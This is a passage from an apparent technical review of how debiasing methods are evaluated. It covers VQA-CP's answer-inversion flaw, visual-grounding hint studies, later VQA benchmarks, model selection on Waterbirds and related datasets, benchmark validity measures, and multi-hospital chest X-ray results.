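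Nearly all researchers also chose their settings on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. The settings that invert the training answers most effectively score best, so choosing this way can make a method exploit the reversal even if its designers never intended it to.

Finally, researchers checked performance on ordinary data by retraining the model on VQA v2 and testing it there. This tests a different copy of the model, trained on answers that are much closer to balanced. A method that inverts the training frequencies changes little when "yes" and "no" are about equally common, so the check can miss the damage the method does when they are not.

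### Random answers and other simple tricks

To show how much these practices matter, Teney and colleagues built several methods that they describe as useless in the real world. They also held out 8,000 examples from the VQA-CP training data so they could test the same trained model on a correlated split.

One method draws a random answer according to the training frequencies for the question type. The inverted version draws in proportion to the reciprocals of those frequencies. If 90% of the training answers are "no" and 10% are "yes", the reciprocals are in the ratio 1 to 9, so the inverted version answers "yes" nine times out of ten. It uses neither the image nor the rest of the question.

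Another trick is to take an ordinary trained model and use its second-highest-scoring answer instead of its highest. On a yes/no question, this usually changes "yes" to "no" or the reverse.

The random-image regulariser resembles published methods more closely. The model trains on each question both with its own image and with an image from another question. For the mismatched pairs, a term with weight λ penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. Without the right image, the model predicts that answer mainly from the question's wording, so a large λ pushes it towards answers that are rare in training.

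The table gives accuracy in percent. The baseline is a standard model that attends to the objects detected in the image.

| Method | Yes/no, correlated split | Yes/no, VQA-CP test | All questions, correlated split | All questions, VQA-CP test | All questions, retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.10 | 25.87 | 37.62 | 10.44 | 31.98 |
| Random, inverted | 55.36 | 83.25 | 24.35 | 31.81 | 27.52 |
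| Baseline | 79.45 | 42.98 | 64.73 | 38.82 | 59.93 |
| Baseline, top answer forbidden | 44.12 | 82.44 | 30.90 | 40.61 | 31.84 |
| Regulariser, λ = 5 | 70.66 | 75.06 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 59.22 |
| Regulariser, λ = 12 | 64.22 | 83.89 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 57.24 |

The scores for opposite answers can add up to more than 100% because ten people answered each question, and an answer can earn credit even if most of them gave a different one.

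The best published method in the comparison, Learned-Mixin, scored 72.78% on the yes/no test questions, more than ten points below the inverted random answers. This method trains the main model together with a predictor that uses only the question type, then discards the predictor before testing. The inverted random answers also scored 49.30% on questions with a number as the answer, compared with 31.12% for the best published method. They got almost none of the remaining, open-ended questions right, because those have too many possible answers to guess. But a simple classifier can recognise which kind of answer a question needs with more than 99% accuracy, so someone could use inverted random answers for the yes/no and number questions and a real model only for the rest.

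Raising λ from 5 to 12 gave a new best overall score on VQA-CP, 55.37%. All of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 8.8 points, and number questions, where it rose by 17.3. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 1.8 points. On the correlated split, accuracy fell on all three kinds of question, and by 5 points overall. On VQA v2, the usual check, it fell by only 2 points.

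The same check almost completely hid the effect of inverting the random answers. The inversion lowered the score on yes/no questions by 14.7 points on the correlated split, but by only 1.4 points after retraining on VQA v2. The check sometimes shows a larger loss. A version of Learned-Mixin with an extra penalty gained 3 points on VQA-CP but lost 7 on VQA v2.

These scores also give a real example of crossing lines. In a mixture of the correlated split and the VQA-CP test set, the baseline is the best of the three trained models if more than 69% of the examples come from the correlated split. The regulariser with λ = 5 is best between 46% and 69%, and λ = 12 is best below 46%. A researcher who tests only on the VQA-CP test set, where this share is 0%, would therefore find λ = 12 best.

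### Visual hints that did not need to be right

A method can also improve accuracy for a different reason from the one its designers give. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) studied two methods that train a model to use the relevant parts of an image. HINT identifies these parts using maps of where people look, and SCR uses written explanations. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, apparently because the models had learned to use the relevant parts.

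Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human hints with irrelevant ones by giving the least relevant regions the highest importance scores. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. HINT scored 48.2% with human hints, 48.0% with irrelevant ones and 48.1% with either kind of random hint. SCR scored between 49.1% and 49.2% in all four cases. The baseline scored 40.1%. Scores did not differ significantly between the kinds of hint, and for each method, models trained with different hints were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions or more.

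Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the hints worked by disrupting what the models had learned about common answers. They tested this with a regulariser that uses no hints and pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9% accuracy.

They also cite a drop in training accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR, and argue that a model that truly used the image would do well on both training and test data. This is weaker evidence, because a model that stops using a helpful attribute loses accuracy on correlated data whether or not it uses the image. The comparison with wrong hints doesn't depend on this argument.

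Models trained with the human hints based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than models trained with the other hints did. The researchers' standard was that the region with the most influence on an answer should be among the three most relevant. Even with human hints, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's met this standard.

Teney and colleagues suggest another possible source of the gain. Human attention maps exist for only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions happen to be distributed more like the test answers. Training further on that subset could help regardless of what the hints contain. Nobody had measured this effect when they wrote.

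### What the benchmark can still measure

Teney and colleagues do not recommend abandoning VQA-CP. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that combine images and text, defends it as a controlled test in which only the pairing of questions and answers changes, so a drop in performance directly reveals shortcut learning. This defence is reasonable when the benchmark is used to diagnose ordinary models, but it does not cover gains from debiasing, which may come from inverting the answers.

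Open-ended questions give better evidence about debiasing because ruling out one answer still leaves hundreds of others. Teney and colleagues trained and tested several methods on only these questions.

| Method | Correlated split: before → after | VQA-CP test: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Random-image regulariser, λ = 4 | 59.14 → 56.89 | 45.96 → 47.95 |
| Unshuffling | 54.74 → 53.98 | 43.33 → 48.06 |
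| Gradient supervision | 54.74 → 56.10 | 43.33 → 44.70 |
| Actively seeking | 45.46 → 46.79 | 31.09 → 34.25 |

Unshuffling trains on separate subsets of the data instead of one shuffled pool. Gradient supervision learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, and a third method, actively seeking, retrieves additional data for each question. The last two improved results on both splits, which inverting the training answers could not do. But the gains are small, and all three methods come from Teney and co-workers. The audit also followed the common practice of reporting results from the training pass that did best on the test set, so its figures may be slightly too high.

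Teney and colleagues mainly recommend testing the same trained model, with the same settings, on both the VQA-CP test set and a random sample of 8,000 held-out training examples. They also advise researchers to concentrate on open-ended questions, tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, and average small improvements over several random seeds. Researchers who credit a regulariser with an improvement should show that the effect changes with the regulariser's weight. For future benchmarks, Teney and colleagues propose several kinds and strengths of shift, so that methods no longer benefit from exploiting one known reversal.

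### Later benchmarks

Three later benchmarks kept the natural training data and looked for unusual cases in the evaluation data.

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) introduced GQA-OOD in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* They group questions by type and subject, such as the colour of roses, and report accuracy separately for common and rare answers within each group. They also provide a validation set with rare answers.

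In *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), Dancette, Cadène and colleagues searched the VQA v2 training data for simple rules that predict the answer from words in the question and objects in the image. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. Their benchmark, VQA-CE, tests models on the 63,298 validation examples for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer.

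In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built nine test sets of rare cases for VQA-VS. Each set covers a different link between the answer and words, objects or combinations of the two. Researchers test the same trained model on all nine sets and choose its settings on ordinary validation data.

The gains seen on VQA-CP mostly disappeared on these tests. The table compares the baseline with Learned-Mixin. The Learned-Mixin results use the version with the extra penalty, except on GQA-OOD, where the method worked better without it.

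| Test | Baseline | Learned-Mixin |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.7 | 52.1 |
| GQA-OOD, rare answers | 42.1 | 32.2 |
| VQA-CE, counterexamples | 33.9 | 34.3 |
| VQA-VS, mean of nine test sets | 46.8 | 45.9 |

Dancette and colleagues tested seven debiasing methods, and none beat the baseline by more than 0.5 points on the counterexamples. The largest gain came from the random-image regulariser, which Teney and colleagues had built to expose the weakness of VQA-CP. Another method gained 19 points on VQA-CP but only 0.45 on the counterexamples, and it lost 14.6 points on the examples solvable with the simple rules.

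Better recognition of images and language helped more than debiasing. LXMERT, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text, beat the baseline and every debiased model on all nine VQA-VS test sets. When Kervadec and colleagues gave a model the correct list of objects in each image, its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Models may therefore fall back on common answers partly because they fail to recognise what is in the image.

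Researchers have continued to use VQA-CP despite the audit. *Visual Perturbation-aware Collaborative Learning for Overcoming the Language Prior Problem* (2022) still uses results on VQA v2 to check for over-correction. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the field's main benchmarks for studying bias, and *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) uses both versions along with a rebalanced one.

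### Testing models without a known training set

Large multimodal models require a different approach, because outside researchers seldom know how often each answer occurred in their training data. These models can still answer many questions without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. It beat both the leading multimodal models and radiologists on the held-out questions.

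One remedy is to look for such regularities before releasing a benchmark. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a text-only model on part of the test set and measure how well it answers the rest. In VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". Removing 54% of the questions, chosen for their predictable answers, lowered a fine-tuned model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0. Its score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap between the two scores unchanged on average.

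Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, instead compare each model's answers with those it gives without the image. Their benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 images of unusual but possible scenes, each with a multiple-choice question. They first ask the question without the image and discard any item that the model answers correctly. They then add the image and count how often the model repeats its earlier answer. GPT-5.5 did so on 26% of the remaining questions and answered 70% correctly. This approach doesn't assume that all models give the same answers without the image, which matters because pairs of models agreed on fewer than 80% of those answers.

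A model could still exploit this design by always rejecting its first answer and guessing among the other three options. It would score perfectly on that measure because it would never repeat itself, but it would answer only a third of the questions correctly. On a yes/no question with a reversed answer, the same strategy would always give the correct answer.

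## Large comparisons: validation data and agreement between benchmarks

Most researchers who used VQA-CP chose their methods' settings on its test set, because the benchmark has no official validation data. Testing any debiasing method requires choosing settings, such as the weight of a penalty or the number of training steps. Different settings can produce anything from an ordinary classifier to an over-corrected one, so the data and score used to choose them affect which method appears best. Comparisons of many methods on many data sets show how large this effect is and whether the best method on one benchmark is also best on others.

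### Which data and which score

The three hypothetical classifiers from the discussion of crossing lines can stand for three settings of a single method. One setting has no effect, one works, and one over-corrects. The table shows how each would score on different validation sets, with the chosen setting in bold.

| Validation data | Score | No effect | Debiased | Over-corrected | Information needed |
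|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated, ρ = 0.95 | average accuracy | **93.3%** | 87.7% | 66.4% | labels |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.95 | worst-class accuracy | **93.3%** | 87.7% | 66.4% | labels |
| Correlated, ρ = 0.95 | worst-group accuracy | 60% | **82%** | 65% | labels and attributes |
| Uncorrelated, ρ = 0.5 | average accuracy | 77.5% | **85.0%** | 78.5% | labels, attributes and the test link |
| Anti-correlated, ρ = 0.05 | average accuracy | 61.8% | 82.3% | **90.7%** | labels, attributes and the test link |

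Average accuracy on correlated data favours classifiers that use the attribute, because the attribute predicts the right answer for 95% of the examples. A researcher who relied on this measure would choose the setting at which the method has no effect, and might conclude that the method doesn't work. Tan and colleagues found that scores on the correlated split poorly predict accuracy after a shift, which is another reason to distrust this measure.

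Validation data with the same correlation as the test data avoid the mismatch, but building them requires already knowing the test correlation. If that correlation is reversed, the over-corrected setting scores best, although it would be a poor choice for anyone unsure about future data.

Worst-group accuracy selects the debiased setting even on correlated data, but it requires knowing the attribute of every validation example, and the result may depend on a handful of examples from the smallest group. Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any one label, doesn't require the attribute. In this example, though, it equals average accuracy and leads to the same mistake, because the link is equally strong for both labels.

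### What the Waterbirds splits change

In Waterbirds, bird type and background are strongly correlated in the training images but uncorrelated in the validation and test images. This affects the reported averages and the choice of settings.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports the accuracy of three networks on each group. The baseline was trained normally. For the second network, Kumar guessed which images were conflicting by blurring every training image and checking whether the baseline's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the conflicting images and for 3.5% to 7.3% of the agreeing ones. Kumar then trained the second network on images drawn equally often from each guessed group. The third network used the true groups instead. The last row of the table combines Kumar's group accuracies with the group sizes in the training data.

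| | Baseline | Guessed groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird, water | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird, land | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird, water | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| Average on the test images | 85.8% | 88.9% | **92.3%** |
| Average with training shares | **97.0%** | 96.0% | 95.3% |

Balancing by the true groups raises the average by 6.5 points on the test images, but lowers it by 1.7 points when the groups are weighted by their shares of the training set. The order of all three networks reverses between the two averages. Kumar trained each network only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the gap between the baseline's two averages is far too large to be chance. Sagawa and colleagues report the average weighted by training shares, while Kumar reports the plain average, so "average accuracy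 on Waterbirds" can mean 85.8% or 97.0% for the same classifier.

The balanced validation set also makes it unusually easy to choose settings. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training data, about 139 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds over land. A random sample of 1,199 training images would contain about 14. If a classifier is 80% accurate on this group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 3.4 points with 139 images and 10.7 points with 14.

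Balancing the backgrounds in the test set makes debiasing look more successful even when measured by worst-class accuracy, which doesn't take the background into account. With balanced backgrounds, Kumar's baseline classifies 75.5% of the waterbirds correctly and the debiased network, which was trained on the true groups, classifies 88.9% correctly, so worst-class accuracy is clearly higher for the debiased network. When the backgrounds have the same shares as in the training data, the figures are 91.8% and 91.6%, and worst-class accuracy is slightly higher for the baseline.

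### Stopping without attribute labels

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz studied how to choose settings in domain generalisation, where researchers train on data from several sources and test on a new one. They also introduced DomainBed, a library for comparing methods under the same conditions. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) summarises one of their criticisms, that researchers who don't explain how they chose their settings may have used the test set to choose them. Delzer and Bender list Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper among several comparisons with mixed results, in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialised methods.

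Yang and colleagues used DomainBed's tuning procedure when they compared 20 methods on 12 data sets. For each method, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the one that did best on validation data, and repeated it with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total.

They also compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training if nobody has recorded the attribute. They measured each rule against an oracle, which stops when worst-group accuracy on the test set is highest. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 10.2 points below the oracle's. The gap was only 2.4 points when training stopped at the highest worst-class accuracy, which was the best rule on 10 of the 12 data sets.

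The table covers six data sets. Cramér's V measures how strongly the label and the attribute are associated, and for two binary variables it equals the absolute value of their correlation. Label imbalance is the difference between the shares of the most and least common labels.

| Data set | Cramér's V | Label imbalance | Cost of overall accuracy | Cost of worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
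| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 0.54 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays from two sources) | 0.32 | 0.97 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| CelebA (hair colour and gender) | 0.31 | 0.70 | 18.6 | 5.0 |
| CheXpert (X-rays) | 0.03 | 0.80 | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 19.9 | 0.1 |

Worst-class accuracy helped most on CheXpert and MIMICNotes, where the label and the attribute are almost independent but one label is much more common than the other. A model that does poorly on the rare label can still have high overall accuracy on these datasets, but its worst-class accuracy will be low.

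The evidence that selecting models by worst-class accuracy also helps against spurious correlations is weaker. It clearly helped on CelebA. It also helped on Waterbirds, but the validation images in that dataset have balanced backgrounds. In CXRMultisite, 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one source and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Yang and colleagues split these X-rays at random, so the validation data keep the correlation between source and diagnosis, and selecting by worst-class accuracy recovered only 1.3 of the 8.2 points. Worst-class accuracy is a sensible choice when labels are unbalanced and nobody has recorded the attribute, but it can't replace attribute labels when the spurious correlation is strong.

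The balanced validation set may also explain deep feature reweighting's large lead on Waterbirds. The method trains its last layer on balanced data from the validation set. Without attribute labels, it can balance only the bird types, but the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are already balanced. In this setting, its worst-group accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 76.3% for classifier retraining, a similar method that balances the labels in the training data. Its lead on CelebA was only 4 points, and it was slightly behind on MetaShift and CXRMultisite.

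Choosing by worst-group accuracy can also favor models with lower precision. Across the models that Yang and colleagues trained, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher mean accuracy over groups but lower worst-class precision. This is plausible when one label is rare. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and a new setting raises the true positive rate from 50% to 80% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The model detects many more of the patients who have the disease, but its precision falls from 51% to 25%.

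### Selection with attribute labels

Lee and colleagues propose recording the attribute for the validation set only. Three of the four earlier image-debiasing papers they examined in detail don't specify how their authors chose settings, and the fourth rearranged the validation data to resemble the test data. Lee and colleagues keep the correlated validation data and choose by the harmonic mean of accuracy on the agreeing and conflicting examples:

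AC score = 2 · A_agree · A_conflict / (A_agree + A_conflict).

The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. For the three hypothetical settings it is 73.5%, 84.9% and 76.2%, so choosing the highest value gives the debiased setting.

The table gives test accuracies averaged over ordinary training and eight debiasing methods, first for selection by average validation accuracy and then for selection by AC score. In the portraits, the label is age and the attribute is gender.

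| Data set | Conflicting training examples | Uncorrelated test set | Conflicting test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 1% | 45.6 → 55.6 | 39.5 → 51.1 |
| Coloured digits | 20% | 91.3 → 91.3 | 90.4 → 90.5 |
| Portraits | 1% | 78.1 → 78.2 | 58.3 → 59.8 |
| Waterbirds | 1% | 62.4 → 67.5 | 36.1 → 54.8 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 66.3 → 72.6 | 42.8 → 61.1 |
| Waterbirds | 20% | 76.6 → 78.1 | 65.1 → 69.9 |

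On Waterbirds with 5% conflicting examples, choosing settings by the AC score added 6.2 points on the uncorrelated test set, more than the 4.7 points by which the best debiasing method beat the baseline. Two papers that choose settings differently could therefore disagree about a method even if they use the same data and code. How settings were chosen made little difference for the portraits, or for coloured digits with many conflicting examples.

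### When the validation set is too small

Scores based on groups work only if the validation set has enough conflicting examples. Delzer and Bender tested what happens when it has almost none. For most of their data sets, they used 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, 98% of the images with each label had the attribute value linked to it, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each conflicting group. The test sets were much larger, with 4,850 images per group in the one for recognising smiling faces.

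Accuracy on a group of two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose one classifier recognises 80% of a group and another recognises 60%, and their errors are independent. On the two images, the better classifier has a 46% chance of scoring higher, a 39% chance of tying and a 15% chance of scoring lower. Trying many settings increases the risk that a researcher picks a worse one by chance.

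Delzer and Bender conclude that this scarcity made model selection and tuning unreliable. The scarcity also limits some of the methods themselves. For example, if deep feature reweighting draws its balanced data from this training set, it has only 32 images, eight from each group.

They compared deep feature reweighting and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a classifier's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It works as follows:

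1. A generator changes each image as little as possible until the classifier changes its prediction.
2. A teacher, who may be a human expert or an unbiased model, judges whether the image's true label has changed as well.
3. If it has not, the classifier has reacted to something irrelevant, such as the background. The altered image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged data, and the process can begin again.

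Many of the added images belong to the conflicting groups, so they weaken the link. The method also provides a selection score, the share of altered images for which the teacher agrees that the label has changed. This score needs no attribute labels but requires a reliable teacher. The other methods receive no such help, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes the best use of the same information. Bender also helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation.

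The other methods in the study require a group label for each image, so Delzer and Bender also tested them with groups inferred by a program that clusters the explanations of individual predictions. The program worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups, which matter most.

### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

Even with a good selection rule, a method's rank may depend on the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with results on CelebA and negatively with results on NICO++. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The standard deviation between methods was about 6 points on both benchmarks, so the disagreement isn't due to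 one of them having become too easy.

NICO++ contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. Yang and colleagues attribute its difficulty mainly to uneven numbers of examples and to combinations of object and context that are missing from the training data, not to a spurious correlation. In their experiments without attribute labels, existing methods improved worst-group accuracy on data sets dominated by spurious correlations or unbalanced labels. The methods improved it little when some attribute values were merely rare, and not at all when combinations were missing. Success on one of these problems is therefore no reason to expect a method to succeed on the others.

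The reversal is also less stable than it seems. Bell and colleagues used results from a setting with at least some attribute labels. Without these labels, deep feature reweighting has the highest score on both Waterbirds and NICO++. Worst-group accuracy on NICO++ is the lowest accuracy among about 360 groups, each with roughly 50 test images. At 38% accuracy, one such group has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than the spread between methods, although comparisons are somewhat more precise than this suggests because the methods share the same test images. The top method on Waterbirds also changed when Bell and colleagues trained the methods themselves, and LISA came first.

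### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- Ordinary training must fail on some groups. They measure the standard deviation of the baseline's accuracy across groups.
- The benchmark must separate methods. They measure the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- It must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones, a property called convergent validity.

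The last requirement needs a definition of "similar". Mutual information, a common measure of the link between label and attribute, isn't enough, because a link is harmless if the model can't detect the attribute. A network that sees only shades of grey can't exploit a link between digits and colours, however strong it is. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models on the worst test group:

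K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model) ].

The reweighted model weights each training example in inverse proportion to its group's size. K is high if reweighting makes the correct labels in the worst group much more probable, and close to zero if it makes no difference. In tests on altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when the link between bird type and background became stronger or when noise obscured the birds, and it fell when noise obscured the backgrounds.

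Bell and colleagues then plotted each benchmark's agreement with every other benchmark against the difference in K. If a benchmark is valid, its agreement should fall as the difference grows. The last column of the table shows how steeply it falls.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
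| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

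Bell and colleagues made Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants to check their approach. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it behaves almost identically. In Animals vs. Plants, the attribute is the continent the photograph comes from, which a model can't exploit because it is too hard to recognise.

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. It tests whether models recognise objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, but it has no attribute labels, so its groups are just the kinds of object. The low spread between these groups means that worst-group accuracy can't show whether models rely on backgrounds.

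MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only on convergent validity. The verdict on MultiNLI, a text data set, is uncertain because its slope comes mostly from comparisons with image data sets, and Bell and colleagues say elsewhere that values of K from image and text models aren't comparable. They also set no numerical thresholds, so whether a data set passes is partly a matter of judgement. For example, Animals vs. Plants separates methods hardly better than ImageNetBG does.

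Benchmarks can also score well on convergent validity because they share a design. Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same group sizes, the same birds and the same K, so their close agreement is unsurprising. It is weak evidence about whether either benchmark resembles the data on which people will use a classifier.

Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K for a new data set and using the method that performed best on the benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight data sets, treating each in turn as new. The suggested method was best or tied for best on five. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% over all eight, compared with 71.5% for group DRO and 72.3% for resampling, the best method on average over the valid benchmarks. On MetaShift, the suggested method scored 7.7 points lower than resampling. The safer conclusion is that a few simple methods are good choices on most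 benchmarks. Resampling, reweighting, classifier retraining and group DRO all had high median scores with little variation between data sets.

### Benchmark links and real links

A set of benchmarks can agree with each other and still be unrepresentative. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that the links in standard benchmarks are both stronger and more widespread than those in ordinary data. They measure two properties. The magnitude of an attribute value a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the shares of the labels in the whole data set and their shares among examples with that value:

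magnitude(a) = KL( P(y), P(y | a) ).

The prevalence is the share of all examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

In a balanced data set with ρ = 0.95, both attribute values are informative. Each has a magnitude of 0.83, so the prevalence is 100% at a threshold of 0.1. Now suppose that half of all examples have label 1, and that an object appears in 10% of the images, 95% of which have label 1. Then 45% of the images without the object have label 1, which is close to the overall rate of 50%. The object still has a magnitude of 0.83, but its absence has a magnitude of only 0.005. The prevalence is therefore 10%, and the other 90% of examples neither follow nor break the correlation between object and label.

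Kuang and colleagues found this pattern in two real data sets. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, skateboards appear more often with men. In the COMPAS data, they examined race and the risk level that the program assigned. At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS, compared with 1 in the standard benchmarks. They also proved that, for two binary variables, a very high prevalence requires the label and the attribute to have nearly the same shares. If the shares match but one value of each variable is far more common than the other, the common attribute value carries almost no information. Two data sets can't establish what correlations in real data are usually like, but the proof gives some reason to think that high prevalence needs special conditions.

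The difference matters for methods that try to find conflicting examples without attribute labels. Kuang and colleagues tested Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure and three related methods. These methods train an auxiliary model that is meant to rely on the attribute, then give more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. The table shows average accuracy on a balanced test set of coloured digits. The last column refers to a modification by Kuang and colleagues.

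| Link in the training data | Baseline | Learning from Failure | Best of the four methods | Learning from Failure, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for all colours | 53.4% | 64.6% | **68.5%** | 68.0% |
| Strong, for few colours | **89.8%** | 63.3% | 82.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak | **91.7%** | 69.7% | 83.5% | 91.1% |
| None | **94.1%** | 70.2% | 84.1% | 93.2% |

All four methods beat the baseline on the usual design and lost to it on every other design. When few examples contain an informative colour, the auxiliary model has to learn the digits themselves. It then gets most examples right, and because the method gives such examples little weight, the final model learns less from most of its training data. The modification scrambles the image patches shown to the auxiliary model, which makes the shapes of the digits hard to learn. This recovers most of the lost performance, but the modified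 method still doesn't beat the baseline when the link between colour and digit is weak or rare.

Lee and colleagues saw the same problem when they only weakened the correlation in the training data. With 20% conflicting training examples, Learning from Failure and two related methods scored below the baseline on the uncorrelated test sets for coloured digits, portraits and Waterbirds. On the portraits, the baseline's accuracy was 95.5% and Learning from Failure's was 83.6%. The baseline was still biased, especially on Waterbirds, where it was 19.5 points less accurate on conflicting examples than on agreeing ones.

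These failures show that a method tested only with a 95% or 99% link may do harm when the link is weaker, so a comparison should include training sets with a weak link and with none. The failures involve methods that guess which examples are conflicting, so they don't show that balancing with recorded groups is harmful when links are weak.

### When the baseline does not fail

A benchmark can also lose its value as models improve. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, planned to use Waterbirds to test whether they could remove a spurious correlation from the representations of three pretrained vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT). They intended to train simple classifiers on these representations and calculate

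score = (acc_removed − acc_original) / (acc_oracle − acc_original),

where acc_original is the accuracy after training on the correlated images, acc_oracle is the accuracy after training on balanced images, and acc_removed is the accuracy after removing the features linked to the background.

The models didn't seem to learn the link in the first place, so Dhimoila and colleagues dropped the score as noisy and uninformative. The score is noisy when the original classifier is almost as accurate as the oracle. If their accuracies are 94% and 95%, a chance difference of one percentage point in acc_removed changes the score by 1, the whole distance from no improvement to complete success.

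Dhimoila and colleagues mention this only briefly and give no accuracies, so it is unclear how small the effect of the background was. Their observation is consistent with an earlier result from Yang and colleagues, who found that pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy. The link between bird type and background in Waterbirds can still mislead other models. Kumar's baseline, a ResNet-50 (an older design) pretrained on the standard ImageNet, had a worst-group accuracy of 57.3%.

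Whether Waterbirds meets Bell and colleagues' first requirement therefore depends on the model. If the baseline does equally well on all four groups, a balanced test set can't distinguish a good debiasing method from one that does nothing. Researchers who move to a stronger model need to remeasure the baseline's group accuracies before using the benchmark, and may need a different correlation. Dhimoila and colleagues suggest coloured digits or other artificial correlations.

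## Evidence from hospital data

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually set the correlation between label and attribute by choosing which examples to include. The correlation varies naturally between hospitals because they treat different patients, use different scanners and record diagnoses differently. The attribute may be the hospital or a patient characteristic such as age, sex or race. Most of the evidence comes from chest X-rays because several hospitals have released large collections of them.

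### A pneumonia model that used the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The researchers trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC.

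| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | **0.931** | 0.815 |

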